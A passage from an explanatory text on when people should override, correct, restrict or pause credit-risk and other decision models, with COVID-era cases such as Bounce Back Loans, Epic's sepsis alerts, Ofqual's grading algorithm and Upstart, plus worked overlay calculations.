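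Some of what looks like private information is already in the bank's files. In *Managers versus Machines*, Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) examined 37,449 ratings of business borrowers at a large US bank between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard proposed each rating, and a manager could change it. Machine-learning algorithms trained on the bank's records reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy, relying mostly on ordinary financial figures. Some of the changes depended on which manager handled the case, so a bank in that position could apply much of its managers' judgement more consistently by building it into the model. But an algorithm can learn only the reasons that recur. If a manager changed a rating because of a real "broken leg", a rare and decisive fact the model lacks, that rating would be among the few the algorithm got wrong. Harding and Vasconcelos did not test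 whether the managers' changes were right.

### Following a bad model and abandoning a good one

People who work with a model can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a model after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still does better than the person. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and sometimes err, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

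During the pandemic, banks risked trusting their models too little or too much. A loss model that produced a probability of default of 32% in 2020 could easily make staff distrust the bank's other models, including scorecards that still ranked applicants correctly. The same model's low figures in 2021 were welcome, and people tend to question welcome results less.

In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found encouraging evidence that people can notice when a score is wrong. They studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's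 account and the family's records, whereas a loan officer who sees only the score and the data behind it has much less to compare it with. The study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have shown, so the workers were catching a software fault. It is harder to notice that a correctly calculated score no longer indicates the same level of risk.

How an employer presents the model also matters. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI system's recommendations critically. This result supports asking officers to examine recommendations more closely, but not asking them to reject recommendations more often.

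The broadest comparison is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved results when the person was better alone, but tended to worsen them when the AI was. The experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023 and used AI systems far weaker than today's, so the average result is out of date. Which of the two is better alone matters more now, because the person starts out ahead on fewer tasks as AI improves.

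### How a bank tests its overrides

A bank can check how well its overrides have performed if it keeps both the model's rating and the final one. *Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012) sets out how to do this for business loans, where a model proposes a grade and a credit expert confirms or changes it. The international Basel rules on bank capital already required banks to track the performance of overrides separately. A single case is not enough to judge by, because even if an expert moves a firm from the worst grade to the best and it defaults a month later, that could be bad luck.

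With enough cases, the bank can ask whether the overrides improved the ranking of borrowers. The usual measure is the accuracy ratio (AR). Pick one borrower who defaulted and one who survived, both at random:

AR = P(the survivor had the better rating) − P(the defaulter had the better rating)

An accuracy ratio (AR) of 1 means every survivor ranked above every defaulter, and 0 means the ratings were no better than chance. Suppose two of five firms default, giving six defaulter-survivor pairs. The model rated the survivor higher in four pairs and the defaulter higher in two, so its AR is 4/6 − 2/6 = 0.33. If an expert had moved one defaulter below one more survivor, the AR would have been 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. Under Tasche's test, the AR should not be lower after overrides than before. A real bank needs far more than two defaults to run this test, and may not have enough. The bank that Harding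 and Vasconcelos studied recorded only 359 defaults in nine years.

For new loans, the bank can check only the overrides that led to a loan, because refused applicants leave no repayment record. It has to compare the default rate on those loans with the rate the scorecard predicted for them. The scorecard already predicts that loans below the cut-off will perform worse than loans above it, so the OCC's observation that they often do does not show that underwriters chose badly. If the scorecard predicts that 8% of a group below the cut-off will default, and only 6% of those the underwriter approved do so, her judgement has added something to the scorecard's prediction, even if the default rate above the cut-off is 3%.

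The bank should also check whether the overrides go mostly in one direction. If experts mostly move borrowers to riskier grades, as the managers did in Harding and Vasconcelos's data, the model's PDs may be too low, or the experts may be too pessimistic. Later defaults can help show which. Some banks allow only downgrades, and there the direction of the overrides isn't evidence of either problem because the rules determine it.

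Finally, the bank can check whether experts override the model too often. Tasche argues that the limit should depend on how good the model is, since a weak model makes more mistakes for experts to correct. He divides the grades into "safe" and "risky", counting a grade as risky if it is more common among firms that default than among firms that survive. He defines the natural error rate as the proportion of all borrowers who default despite a safe grade or survive despite a risky one, and proposes it as an upper limit on the override rate.

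If the scores of defaulters and survivors follow two bell curves of equal width, the dividing line lies halfway between their centres, and the error rate depends only on the AR:

Natural error rate = Φ(−Φ⁻¹((AR + 1) / 2) / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The limit is about 32% of ratings with an AR of 0.5, 18% with 0.8, and 12% with 0.9. Tasche repeated the calculation with a more realistic set of 17 grades and got fairly similar results.

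The limit is generous. If 20 of 1,000 firms default and a model has an AR of 0.8, it gives safe grades to about 18% of the defaulters (roughly four firms) and risky grades to about 18% of the survivors (roughly 178). Most of those 178 were probably risky firms that happened to survive, and no expert could have picked them out in advance, so Tasche treats the figure as a ceiling. If a bank exceeds it, either the experts are changing ratings that were right or the model is weaker than the bank believed. If the bank is well below it, the model may be good or the experts may not be checking its ratings carefully, and the bank can't tell which from the figure alone.

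### Whether evidence from normal times applies in a crisis

None of this research covers a crisis like 2020. The sales forecasts date from 2003 to 2005, the slider experiment ran in the winter of 2018–19, and the US bank's ratings come from a long economic expansion. The Chinese lender's experience comes closest to a change of regime. The lender had relied on AI alone since 2021. After regulators capped interest rates, the model could no longer make up for high risk by charging more, so it rejected too many applicants, and the company brought loan officers back in mid-2023. But the cap changed the terms of lending, not how borrowers behaved, and the company wanted to make more loans.

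People can be expected to do better in a crisis than these studies suggest. The worse a model's predictions are, the less someone needs to know to improve on them. Replacing a PD of 32% with 9%, the worst rate on record, takes no special insight and would probably have been an improvement. The decisive fact is also easier to find in a crisis. In normal times an underwriter has to discover something particular about each borrower, and often sees something that isn't there. In March 2020 one public announcement about wages applied to millions of borrowers, and anyone could check it.

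Unlike a broken leg, however, the announcement did not determine the correct prediction. Meehl's argument justifies lowering the model's PDs, but not by any particular amount. Credit officers' experience was also less useful than usual, because it came from the same earlier recessions that had skewed the models' estimates.

Errors are also less likely to cancel out in a crisis. If 100 loan officers each misjudge their own borrowers, some will be too optimistic and others too pessimistic, so much of the error cancels out. But if one committee raises the PD by three percentage points on the whole £1,000m of loans, with an LGD of 50%, it adds £15m to the provision, and no other judgement offsets the error if the committee is wrong. Fildes and colleagues could average over thousands of changes, whereas a bank in 2020 made a few very large ones.

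The size of a change is probably also a poorer guide to whether people know something the model does not. Large changes did well in the sales data because people needed a good reason to risk making them. It takes no courage for a bank to make a large adjustment when every bank is making them and the accounting board has told them all to consider it.

Tasche's limit assumes that the model's PDs are right on average. If a crisis doubles every PD, experts who correct the ratings one by one may have to override nearly all of them, so the bank should recalibrate the model instead. If the crisis makes the model rank borrowers less accurately and the AR falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the limit should rise from 18% to 32%, but the bank cannot measure the new AR until enough borrowers have defaulted. Until then, it may mistake justified overrides for excessive ones.

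### When an override is likely to help

The evidence suggests some conditions that a colleague can check before anyone knows the outcome. For example, a credit officer might want to downgrade a hotel's credit rating.

1. The officer can name a fact, and someone else can confirm it. "The government closed this hotel on 20 March" passes, and "hospitality looks shaky" does not. The officer should write the reason down, which happens less often than companies think. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their changes, but none of the four that they observed did it effectively.

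2. The model has not already counted the fact. If the rating has fallen because the hotel's turnover collapsed in April, a downgrade for the closure may count the same loss twice. One way to check is to see how far the rating has moved since the closure.

3. There is some basis for the size of the change as well as its direction, such as the hotel's cash balance and monthly costs, which show how long it can survive without guests.

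4. The officer gains nothing from the answer. It is a bad sign if the change helps someone to meet a target, or comes from a friend of the owner.

5. Earlier overrides of the same kind turned out better than the model's own ratings. For a new kind of event there will be no such record, so the bank should keep both ratings and set a date for comparing them with what happened to the hotel.

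## Choosing whether to correct, restrict or pause the model

A credit officer with good evidence about one hotel can change that hotel's rating without changing the model. If a fault affects thousands of borrowers, the bank has to decide whether to correct, restrict or pause the model. Even if the model is proven faulty, its replacement may be worse at deciding on loan applications and calculating the provision, which the bank still has to do.

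### Comparing the model with its fallback

Suppose a working model is worth B to the bank each week, a broken one costs it H, and the fallback is worth F whether or not the model works. If p is the probability that the model is broken, keeping it in service is worth (1 − p)B − pH on average. The bank does better by pausing when F is higher than that, which happens when

p > (B − F) / (B + H)

The top line is what the bank gives up by pausing a working model, and the bottom line is the full difference between a working model and a broken one.

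With B = 100 and H = 300, the threshold is 40/400, or 10%, if the fallback is a team of underwriters worth 60. The bank should pause the model if the chance that it is broken exceeds 10%, even if the model is quite likely to be fine. With a better fallback, worth 90, the threshold falls to 2.5%. If there is no fallback and the work stops, F is 0 and the threshold is 25%. The bank should still pause the model above that threshold, because earning nothing is better than a large enough risk of losing 300.

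Nobody knows these numbers precisely in the first weeks of a crisis, but the formula shows which guesses matter. With a fallback of 60, raising H from 300 to 900 lowers the threshold from 10% to 4%. Staff who put the chance of failure between 20% and 40% should pause the model in either case, so they don't need to agree on H. The bank has the most control over F, mainly before the crisis, when it can still train underwriters or keep an older model working.

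F often changes when the model breaks, because the same conditions may also mislead the underwriters. Suppose their decisions are worth 60 in ordinary conditions but lose 100 when the model breaks. The threshold then rises from 10% to about 17%.

### The cost of switching and the value of switching back

Handing work over to people and back costs money. If this cost, spread over the pause, is S per week, the threshold becomes (B − F + S) / (B + H). With a fallback of 60 and a total switching cost of 40, a two-week pause adds 20 a week and raises the threshold to 15%. Over twenty weeks, the same cost adds 2 a week, and the threshold is 10.5%. Stopping a system that acts on its own can cost more, because it may leave a job half done.

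A pause is also reversible, and that has a value of its own. Suppose the chance that the model is broken is 15%, the fallback is worth 60, and staff can find out for certain within a week. Over ten weeks, ignoring switching costs, the bank's options are worth:

| What the bank does | Average value over ten weeks |
|---|---|
| Keeps the model running and never checks it | 400 |
| Abandons the model for all ten weeks | 600 |
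| Keeps the model running for a week while staff check it | 886 |
| Pauses the model for a week while staff check it | 906 |

Most of the gain comes from the check. Pausing the model during the check adds only 20, so with a switching cost of 40, it would be better to leave the model running while staff investigate.

That changes if mistakes made during the week are hard to undo. A lender can still offer a loan to an applicant it wrongly refused, but it can't easily recover money from a borrower it should have refused. One compromise is to delay only the approvals for a few days. It also helps to keep a paused model running in the background without acting on its results, because otherwise the bank will have no recent evidence to support bringing it back.

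### Matching the intervention to the fault

Correction works when the model's output is a number and people know in which direction it is wrong. If a loss model estimates a 32% probability of default when the worst default rate on record is 9%, the estimate is almost certainly too high, so the bank can lower it and still use the model's ranking of borrowers. Suppose a corrected model is worth 90 a week if the original was working and 40 if it was broken. With a 15% chance that the original was broken, the corrected model has an expected value of 82.5 a week, compared with 60 for the fallback and 40 for the uncorrected model. But the direction of the error can change, as it did between 2020 and 2021, and a bank that left its 2020 correction in place would have made the 2021 error worse.

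Overrides suit model errors that differ from case to case. Two restaurants with the same score may have very different prospects in a lockdown if only one has a takeaway business, so no single correction is right for both. An underwriter can tell them apart, but reviewing 1,000 applications at half an hour each would take 13 people a week. Underwriters have also often made worse decisions than the model in ordinary times.

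A bank should consider a restriction when only some uses of the model are unsafe. Suppose 80% of a lender's applicants are salaried and the rest are self-employed. The scorecard has a 2% chance of being broken for the salaried and a 50% chance for the self-employed. The average is 11.6%, just above the 10% threshold, so a manager looking only at this figure would pause the scorecard for everybody and get 60. If the lender sends only the self-employed to underwriters, it gets about 86.

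Pausing a model makes sense when nobody knows the size and direction of its errors. In April 2020, a scorecard that relied on recent arrears and time with the present employer could have been too generous to a waiter on a payment holiday and too harsh on a nurse who had just changed jobs. The bank would have had no obvious number of points to add to or subtract from the scores. If a bank paused a loss model, it might use a cruder estimate instead, such as average losses in an earlier recession.

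### UK rules on restrictions and exceptions

The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles, which took effect in May 2024, cover restrictions on models in Principle 5.2. When a bank finds a serious fault in a model, the regulator also expects it to record what is wrong, track the repair in its model inventory, and report to the model's owners, users and validators, and to senior management.

Principle 5.3 covers exceptions, where a bank keeps using a model that it would normally have to stop using. The model may be unapproved or unvalidated, or staff may be using it for something other than its intended purpose. It may keep breaching its performance limits, or back-tests may suggest that its results don't match what happened. For its important models, a bank must decide in advance which exceptions it would allow and who must be told about them. Exceptions for how a model is used must be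 temporary, come with post-model adjustments and have senior managers' support.

The bank sets a maximum tolerance for exceptions in performance and the triggers for action. A lender whose scorecard predicts a 3% default rate might set an alert at 3.5% and a maximum of 4%. If the actual rate reached 4.2%, the lender would apply the controls in its policy, such as an alternative model, closer review and more frequent monitoring, and start to recalibrate or rebuild the scorecard.

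These limits measure the model's error, but the threshold for pausing it should also depend on what would replace it. Two banks with the same faulty scorecard may need different tolerances for error if one has forty experienced underwriters and the other has none. The principles leave each bank to decide how to account for this. They also let a bank restrict a model when a breach is likely but has not yet occurred, which matters because defaults may take a year to appear.

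### Tighter lending in 2020

Some lenders kept using credit scores in 2020 but tightened their requirements for borrowers. Reuters reported in April that JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, would require a credit score of at least 700 and a deposit of 20% from most new mortgage applicants. Existing mortgage customers and a programme for people on lower incomes were exempt. The bank made the change partly because of doubts about credit and partly to free staff for a surge in refinancing applications.

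If the score has stopped ranking borrowers correctly, raising the cut-off doesn't help, but requiring a larger deposit does. If a borrower with a 20% deposit defaults and her house sells for 15% less than she paid, the sale still covers the loan before selling costs, however wrong her score was.

Wells Fargo went further and, at the end of April, stopped taking applications for home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against their houses. Its fallback was to open no new credit lines, so F was close to zero for that product.

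Lenders also added manual checks. Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys mortgages from US lenders, told them to confirm that a self-employed applicant's business was open, for instance from recent invoices or by telephone. The restriction applied to the group whose records had become least reliable. It required lenders to establish one fact that anyone could verify and left the rest of the assessment unchanged.

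None of this shows whether lenders were right to tighten their rules. State support kept defaults low in 2020, so many rejected applicants would probably have kept up their payments for at least a year. But lenders could not have known how long the support would last.

### Bounce Back Loans

The British government did the opposite and told banks to lend to small businesses without the usual credit checks. Under its earlier programme, the Coronavirus Business Interruption Loan Scheme (CBILS), which started in March 2020, the government guaranteed 80% of each loan, but lenders still had to assess each borrower. Lenders rejected many applicants, and approval took several weeks on average (Wilson and Kacer, 2026, *Default, Fraud, and Fraud Classification in UK COVID-19 Loan Schemes*), which was too long for a café with a month's cash.

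The Bounce Back Loan Scheme opened on 4 May. Firms could borrow up to a quarter of their self-reported turnover, to a maximum of £50,000. According to *Investigation into the Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2020) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, the design removed credit and affordability checks to shorten the time between application and payment. The government was bypassing the models because they were slow, whether or not they were wrong, and aimed to pay most borrowers within 24 to 48 hours.

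The British government knew the risks of the Bounce Back Loan Scheme. Ross and Kehoe (2026), in *Boris Johnson's government was warned a Covid loan scheme was vulnerable*, quote a letter in which the head of the British Business Bank, the state-owned bank that ran the scheme, warned the business secretary about fraud and "considerable credit risk". The National Audit Office concluded in *The Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2021) that the government had put speed above every other aspect of value for money and was prepared to tolerate very high losses.

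The UK government's *COVID-19 loan guarantee schemes repayment data* (2025) gives the position at 30 June 2025:

| | Bounce Back Loans | CBILS |
|---|---|---|
| Amount borrowed | £46.48bn | £25.83bn |
| Paid to lenders under the guarantee | £11.15bn | £1.03bn |
| Share of loans on which the government has paid | 25.8% | 9.5% |
| Loans that lenders suspect of fraud | £1.88bn | £0.06bn |

By December 2026 the cost of the Bounce Back scheme had reached £11.9bn, according to Ross and Kehoe. The government can still recover some of the money, and some of the remaining loans will fail.

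If Bounce Back loans had cost the state the same share of the amount borrowed as CBILS loans, about 4%, the bill in June 2025 would have been around £1.9bn, about £9bn less than it was. The missing checks do not account for all of that difference, because Bounce Back borrowers were smaller firms, many of them too weak to get a CBILS loan, and the state covered all of each loss instead of 80%.

Wilson and Kacer compared just over a million loans to limited companies in the two schemes. The odds of default were about three times as high for Bounce Back borrowers, and the odds that the lender recorded a fraud were about 160 times as high. Ordinary credit scores still helped separate the firms that defaulted from those that didn't. The lenders' models could therefore have ranked these applicants in 2020, even if the predicted default rates were wrong.

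Lenders could have detected some of the fraud without a model. Wilson and Kacer found 1,904 loans, worth £76m, to companies that had dissolved before the pandemic or were set up after the government announced the scheme. A search of the public company register would have caught every one. The regime change that undermined credit scores did not affect this check, so the government had no statistical reason to let lenders skip it. According to written answers to a UK parliamentary committee, lenders also had no shared way to spot a firm applying to several banks at once until 26 June 2020, more than seven weeks after the scheme opened. Banks had made around 800,000 loans in the first month.

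The official fraud figure is probably too low. Banks could reclaim their losses whether or not they called a default a fraud, so they had little reason to investigate. Wilson and Kacer estimate that, among comparable defaulted loans, newer "challenger" banks recorded fraud at 40% to 50% of the main banks' rate. But some of the loans that lenders flagged as suspected fraud may be honest failures. Enforcement continues, and the UK government's *Government response to the final report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* reports that 2,940 company directors have been disqualified over COVID loans.

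The loan schemes also helped firms survive. An evaluation for the British Business Bank, which Wilson and Kacer cite, estimated that without the schemes between 158,000 and 669,000 borrowers could have closed for good by the end of 2022, and put the benefits at about 3.8 times the costs. The range is very wide, and the estimate covers all the schemes together, so it cannot show whether Bounce Back loans were worth making without checks. Bypassing the slow credit assessment may well have been right in May 2020, but dropping the quick factual checks too is harder to defend, since a search of the register takes minutes.

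### The sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alarm came from the Epic Sepsis Model, software that hundreds of US hospitals use to score patients' records and alert staff when the score is high. Nurses had complained of too many alerts, three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived. The hospital's committee on clinical AI made the decision, according to a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee. Because of COVID-19, many feverish patients now had a virus rather than the bacterial infection that the alarm usually indicated.

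A later study of 24 hospitals supported the nurses. In the three weeks after a hospital's first COVID-19 case, alerts per day rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue* reports. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%, according to EHRIntelligence, a health technology news site.

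More alerts do not prove that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the patients who remained were sicker, and the researchers quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows* accept that this can explain the higher share. The case for a pause was still strong. Nurses have limited time, and even a correct alert can take them away from someone who needs them more, so the same accuracy was less useful when wards were crowded.

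The fallback was the doctors and nurses, who had recognised sepsis before the software existed. The model was also weaker than its users had thought. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, summarises a study of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan in 2018–19, in which the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) and sent alerts for 18% of all stays. By those figures, only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. Because B was so low and the fallback was competent, a small chance of further deterioration was enough to justify the pause.

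In April 2020, the hospital's committee acted without that study, relying on the nurses' reports and its members' medical knowledge. It could act within weeks because it already existed and had the authority. Neither study measured what happened to patients while the alerts were off, so nobody knows whether the pause prevented or caused deaths. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the 24-hospital study, argued in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that hospitals need a way to anticipate and handle such surges, starting with clinical AI governance.

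### England's exam grades

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had no working system to return to when it withdrew its grading algorithm in August 2020. The government had cancelled that summer's exams, including the A-levels that universities use to select students. Teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have got, and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most classes, the algorithm took the school's results from recent years, adjusted them for the new pupils' earlier exam results, and gave out the resulting grades in rank order, without using the grades teachers had sent in. An outstanding pupil was therefore unlikely to get a top grade at a school where nobody had earned one in years.

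Ofqual had tested the method on 2019 data, but teachers had not ranked pupils that year. Ofqual had to take the rankings from the exam results instead, which made the test easier than the real task.

Pupils received their grades on 13 August, and about 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools, where such classes are more common. To remedy individual injustices, the government offered a form of override in which schools could appeal on the basis of mock exams. Ofqual published the rules for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. Two days later, after protests by pupils and schools, Ofqual and the government gave every pupil the teachers' grade, or the algorithm's grade if it was higher.

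The algorithm was permanently withdrawn after public evidence that individual pupils with good records had received inexplicable grades. The 39% figure was weaker evidence than it looked because teachers had graded generously. About 25% of A-level grades in England were A or A* in 2019. The algorithm would have raised that share to about 28%, and the final figure was about 38%. Nobody can say which grades were more accurate for each pupil, since the exams never took place.

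On average, the algorithm kept grades roughly in line with earlier years, as Ofqual wanted. But a pupil who loses a university place gains nothing when another pupil's grade is too high. Adding all the results into one B and one H hides that loss, so such a decision also needs a limit on the harm to any one person.

Teachers had already submitted grades that could replace the algorithm's, but the switch came only after universities had spent four days filling places based on the algorithm's results. Universities then had to find room for thousands more students who met their offers, and the government lifted its limit on student numbers. If Ofqual had checked for implausible individual grades before results day, it could have had people review those pupils' cases or used the teachers' grades from the start. When the government cancelled exams again in January 2021, it chose teachers' grades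 without an algorithm, and the share of top grades rose further.

### Upstart's cautious model

Upstart, an American company, uses AI models to assess borrowers for banks and investors. Over the summer of 2025, its model approved fewer people, set higher interest rates and offered smaller loans, although nobody at the company switched anything off that year. The share of applications that turned into loans fell from 23.9% in the second quarter to 20.6% in the third, while applications rose by more than 30%. On about two million applications, that is nearly 70,000 fewer loans than at the second-quarter rate.

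In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), managers explain that the model had reacted to a rise in the company's index of economic risk, and to borrowers repaying early, which reduces the interest that makes up for defaults. The index soon fell again. Chief executive David Girouard said that the model had perhaps overreacted, but he also said "we don't overrule the model". Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, said that the company had been "knowingly making a choice" to be more conservative. Both statements can be true if people decided how strongly the model should react when they designed it, and then let its results stand.

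The model was reacting partly to noise. It adjusts to the latest repayments, including those of particular groups such as federal employees, and small samples vary by chance. If 5% of 2,000 borrowers normally miss a payment, the share will often fall anywhere between 4.5% and 5.5% with no change in the economy. Upstart chose to adjust the model itself. Gu said a new calibration method should cut the unwanted monthly swings by about half. Upstart kept the model in service throughout, with no fallback.

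Girouard argued that a model that overreacts is better than one that underreacts. This is often right for a lender, because a bad loan can lose much more than a good one earns. If a good loan earns $500 and a bad one loses $4,000, the lender should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 500/4,500, or 11%, which is the pause threshold with F = 0. Upstart has another reason to leave its model alone. It earns most of its revenue from fees, while banks and investors fund most of the loans, so if it loosened the model, they might suspect it of doing so to increase its sales.

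Upstart arranged about $2.9bn of loans in the quarter, below the $3.3bn analysts had expected, and its shares opened 14.8% lower the next day, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). One analyst found the company's explanation confusing and at odds with the rest of the market. Upstart also cut its 2025 revenue forecast from about $1.055bn to $1.035bn, according to the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), in which a shareholder alleges that the company had calibrated the model, known as Model 22, too conservatively while praising it to investors. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) reports that this was at least the second securities suit over the company's risk algorithms.

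Upstart's business had recovered by August 2026, when the company reported 50% growth in lending and 42% growth in quarterly revenue (PYMNTS, *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch*, 2026). But this growth does not show whether the model was wrong in the summer of 2025, because the people it refused then left no repayment record with Upstart. The company could have found out by approving a small random sample of the applicants the model had just begun to refuse and tracking how many repaid.

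## Calculating the size of an overlay

Once a bank has decided to keep using its loss model and correct it with an overlay, it has to calculate the size of the overlay. Every method that banks used depends on one or two assumptions that nobody could check at the time, and a modest change in those assumptions can raise or lower the provision by a third or more.

### One loan book in 2020 and 2021

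The same £1,000m of loans has an LGD of 50% and a normal PD of 2%. In June 2020 the bank's model gives a PD of 6%, so the ECL is £30m. This model reacts less to a fall in GDP than the equation that gave 32%. The analysts agree that a recession this deep would normally cause that many defaults, but the model takes no account of state support. The recession has added four percentage points to the normal PD, and they assume that support will prevent half of the extra defaults. That makes the PD 4% and the ECL £20m, so they subtract £10m from the model's ECL.

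The size of the overlay depends on the assumption that support prevents half of the extra defaults. If support prevents only a quarter of them, the PD is 5% and the overlay should be −£5m. If it prevents three quarters, the PD is 3% and the overlay should be −£15m.

By June 2021, the growth forecasts are good, arrears are low, and the model gives a PD of 1.2%. The analysts don't believe borrowers have become safer than they were before the pandemic. If support prevented the missing defaults, the PD should return to 2%. If support only postponed them, the analysts expect a PD of 4%. They give postponement a one-in-four chance, which makes the PD 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 4% = 2.5%. The ECL is then £12.5m, so this time they add £6.5m to the model's output.

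| | June 2020 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| PD from the model | 6% | 1.2% |
| ECL from the model | £30m | £6m |
| PD after judgement | 4% | 2.5% |
| Provision | £20m | £12.5m |
| Overlay | −£10m | +£6.5m |
| Overlay as a share of the model's ECL | −33% | +108% |
| UK banks' average adjustment | −9% | +21% |
| UK banks' range | from a cut of over 30% to a rise of 73% | from a rise of 7% to a rise of 78% |

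The UK figures come from Saporta's letter. They include in-model adjustments as well as overlays, and the averages are weighted. The example's cut in 2020 is close to the largest that UK banks made, and its increase in 2021 is larger than any of theirs. A bank with this loan book that made the average adjustment would have lowered the PD from 6% to about 5.5% in 2020 and raised it from 1.2% to about 1.45% in 2021.

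### Why the sign changed

Between the two dates, the model's ECL fell by £24m, while the analysts' own estimate fell by only £7.5m. The overlay changed from negative to positive because the model's figure started above the analysts' estimate and finished below it. Both errors arose from how the model handled state support. It left the support out in 2020, and in 2021 it counted the effects of that support as evidence that borrowers were healthy. If the analysts had kept subtracting £10m, the 2021 provision would have been negative.

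Deutsche Bank (2020) reported that its charge for credit losses fell from €761m in the second quarter to €273m in the third. It had released provisions on performing loans because the economic outlook had improved, but it enlarged its overlay because it was unsure of that outlook.

Some banks had positive adjustments from the start. The Belgian bank KBC set aside €784m for the pandemic in the first nine months of 2020, and KBC's *3Q2020 company presentation* (2020) attributes €637m of it to an overlay and €147m to the models. So whether an overlay should have been positive or negative in 2020 depended on how strongly the bank's model had reacted. A model that raised the PD on the £1,000m of loans to only 3% would have needed an overlay of +£5m to reach the same £20m.

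Such overlays could also be too small. According to the EBA's *Main takeaways from the IFRS 9 monitoring report* (2022), the banks whose PDs had risen least in the pandemic used overlays, but in many cases these changed the ECL by less than 10%. The EBA doubted that this could make up for the unresponsive PDs. On the model that gives 3%, a 10% overlay would add £1.5m, while the analysts wanted to add £5m.

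Human judgement had more influence on profits as the models' results improved. *Financial reporting of European banks in the context of Covid-19* (2021), a survey of 26 banks by the audit firm Mazars, found that changes in adjustments accounted on average for 54% of the effect of expected credit losses on profit in the first half of 2021, up from 27% at the end of 2020. Nine of the banks made a net profit from their provisions in that half-year, while none had done so in 2020.

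### Changing the weights on economic scenarios

The quickest way for a bank to change a provision is to change the probability weight it gives each economic scenario, which doesn't require changing the model or reviewing individual borrowers. The bank needs a view of the economy and, if it wants to defend the new weights, some evidence for them.

Suppose the 6% in June 2020 is an average of three scenarios: a central one with a PD of 5% and a weight of 60%, a severe one with 9% and 30%, and a mild one with 3% and 10%. To bring the average down to 4%, the bank would have to give the mild scenario a weight of at least 50%. It would then be telling shareholders, in the middle of a lockdown, that a mild recession was at least as likely as the other two scenarios combined. But the analysts think the recession will be deep and that fewer borrowers than usual will default in it, and the bank can't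 express that view through scenario weights. Changing the weights makes sense when a bank has changed its mind about the economy, but it is a poor way to correct the link between the economy and defaults.

The effect of changing the weights also varies widely between banks. According to Saporta, putting all the weight on the most severe scenario in June 2021 would have raised the ECL by 68% at the average UK bank, 3% at the least sensitive bank and 251% at the most sensitive. Moving ten percentage points of weight to that scenario, taken proportionally from the existing mix, would therefore have raised the ECL by about 7%, 0.3% and 25% respectively. A committee setting the weights needs to see these figures to know how much its decision will change the ECL.

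UK banks gave their most severe scenario a weight of between 2% and 30%. Some based the weight on how likely the scenario was, and others on how the resulting loss compared with past losses. Several moved weight towards the worse scenarios late in the process, and Saporta saw no sign of robust analysis behind those changes. The EBA noticed that some EU banks had instead changed scenarios or weights to reduce the impact of the worst case.

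### Capping, smoothing or delaying an economic input

A cap, such as HSBC used in 2020, stops the model from extrapolating too far. To set one, the bank needs to know the range of data behind the model and where the model's results stop being believable. With the equation that doubles the PD for every three points of lost growth, a cap at −4% reduces a PD of 32% to 8%, and an ECL of £160m to £40m. Moving the cap by one point changes the ECL considerably, to about £32m at −3% or about £50m at −5%.

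Once the forecast has passed the cap, the provision is the same whether the bank expects the economy to shrink by 6% or by 12%. Somebody has to remember this when the forecast gets worse.

Some banks smoothed GDP instead, a practice that the EBA thought deserved closer scrutiny. If a bank replaces a 10% fall and a 5% recovery with their average, it enters −2.5% into the equation for both years. The PD is then about 5.7% each year, instead of 32% followed by 1%. These PDs look more sensible, but GDP did not fall by 2.5% in either year, and the bank has no reason beyond appearance to average over two years instead of three. Other banks in the EBA's review had not updated their forecasts since before the pandemic, which avoided implausible results by leaving out the crisis.

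Delaying an input is better justified, because payment holidays and wage support did delay defaults. The bank needs to estimate how long the support will last. In June 2020 the model's PD of 6% means that 1.5% of borrowers default each quarter, compared with a normal 0.5%. If the bank assumes that the recession will start to affect borrowers two quarters late, the default rates for the next four quarters are 0.5%, 0.5%, 1.5% and 1.5%, or 4% in total. This gives the same £20m that the analysts reached by assuming that support would prevent half of the extra defaults.

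The choice between the two assumptions matters a great deal for the following year, when the bank will still bear the losses from any defaults that support postponed rather than prevented. Assuming a delay can also temporarily remove losses from the accounts, because the ECL on Stage 1 loans covers only defaults expected in the next 12 months. If the bank assumes the recession will come a full year later, the PD on Stage 1 loans falls to 2% and the ECL to £10m, the same as without a pandemic, even though the bank still expects the defaults after those 12 months. The same delay changes little for loans in Stage 2.

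### Raising PDs for exposed sectors

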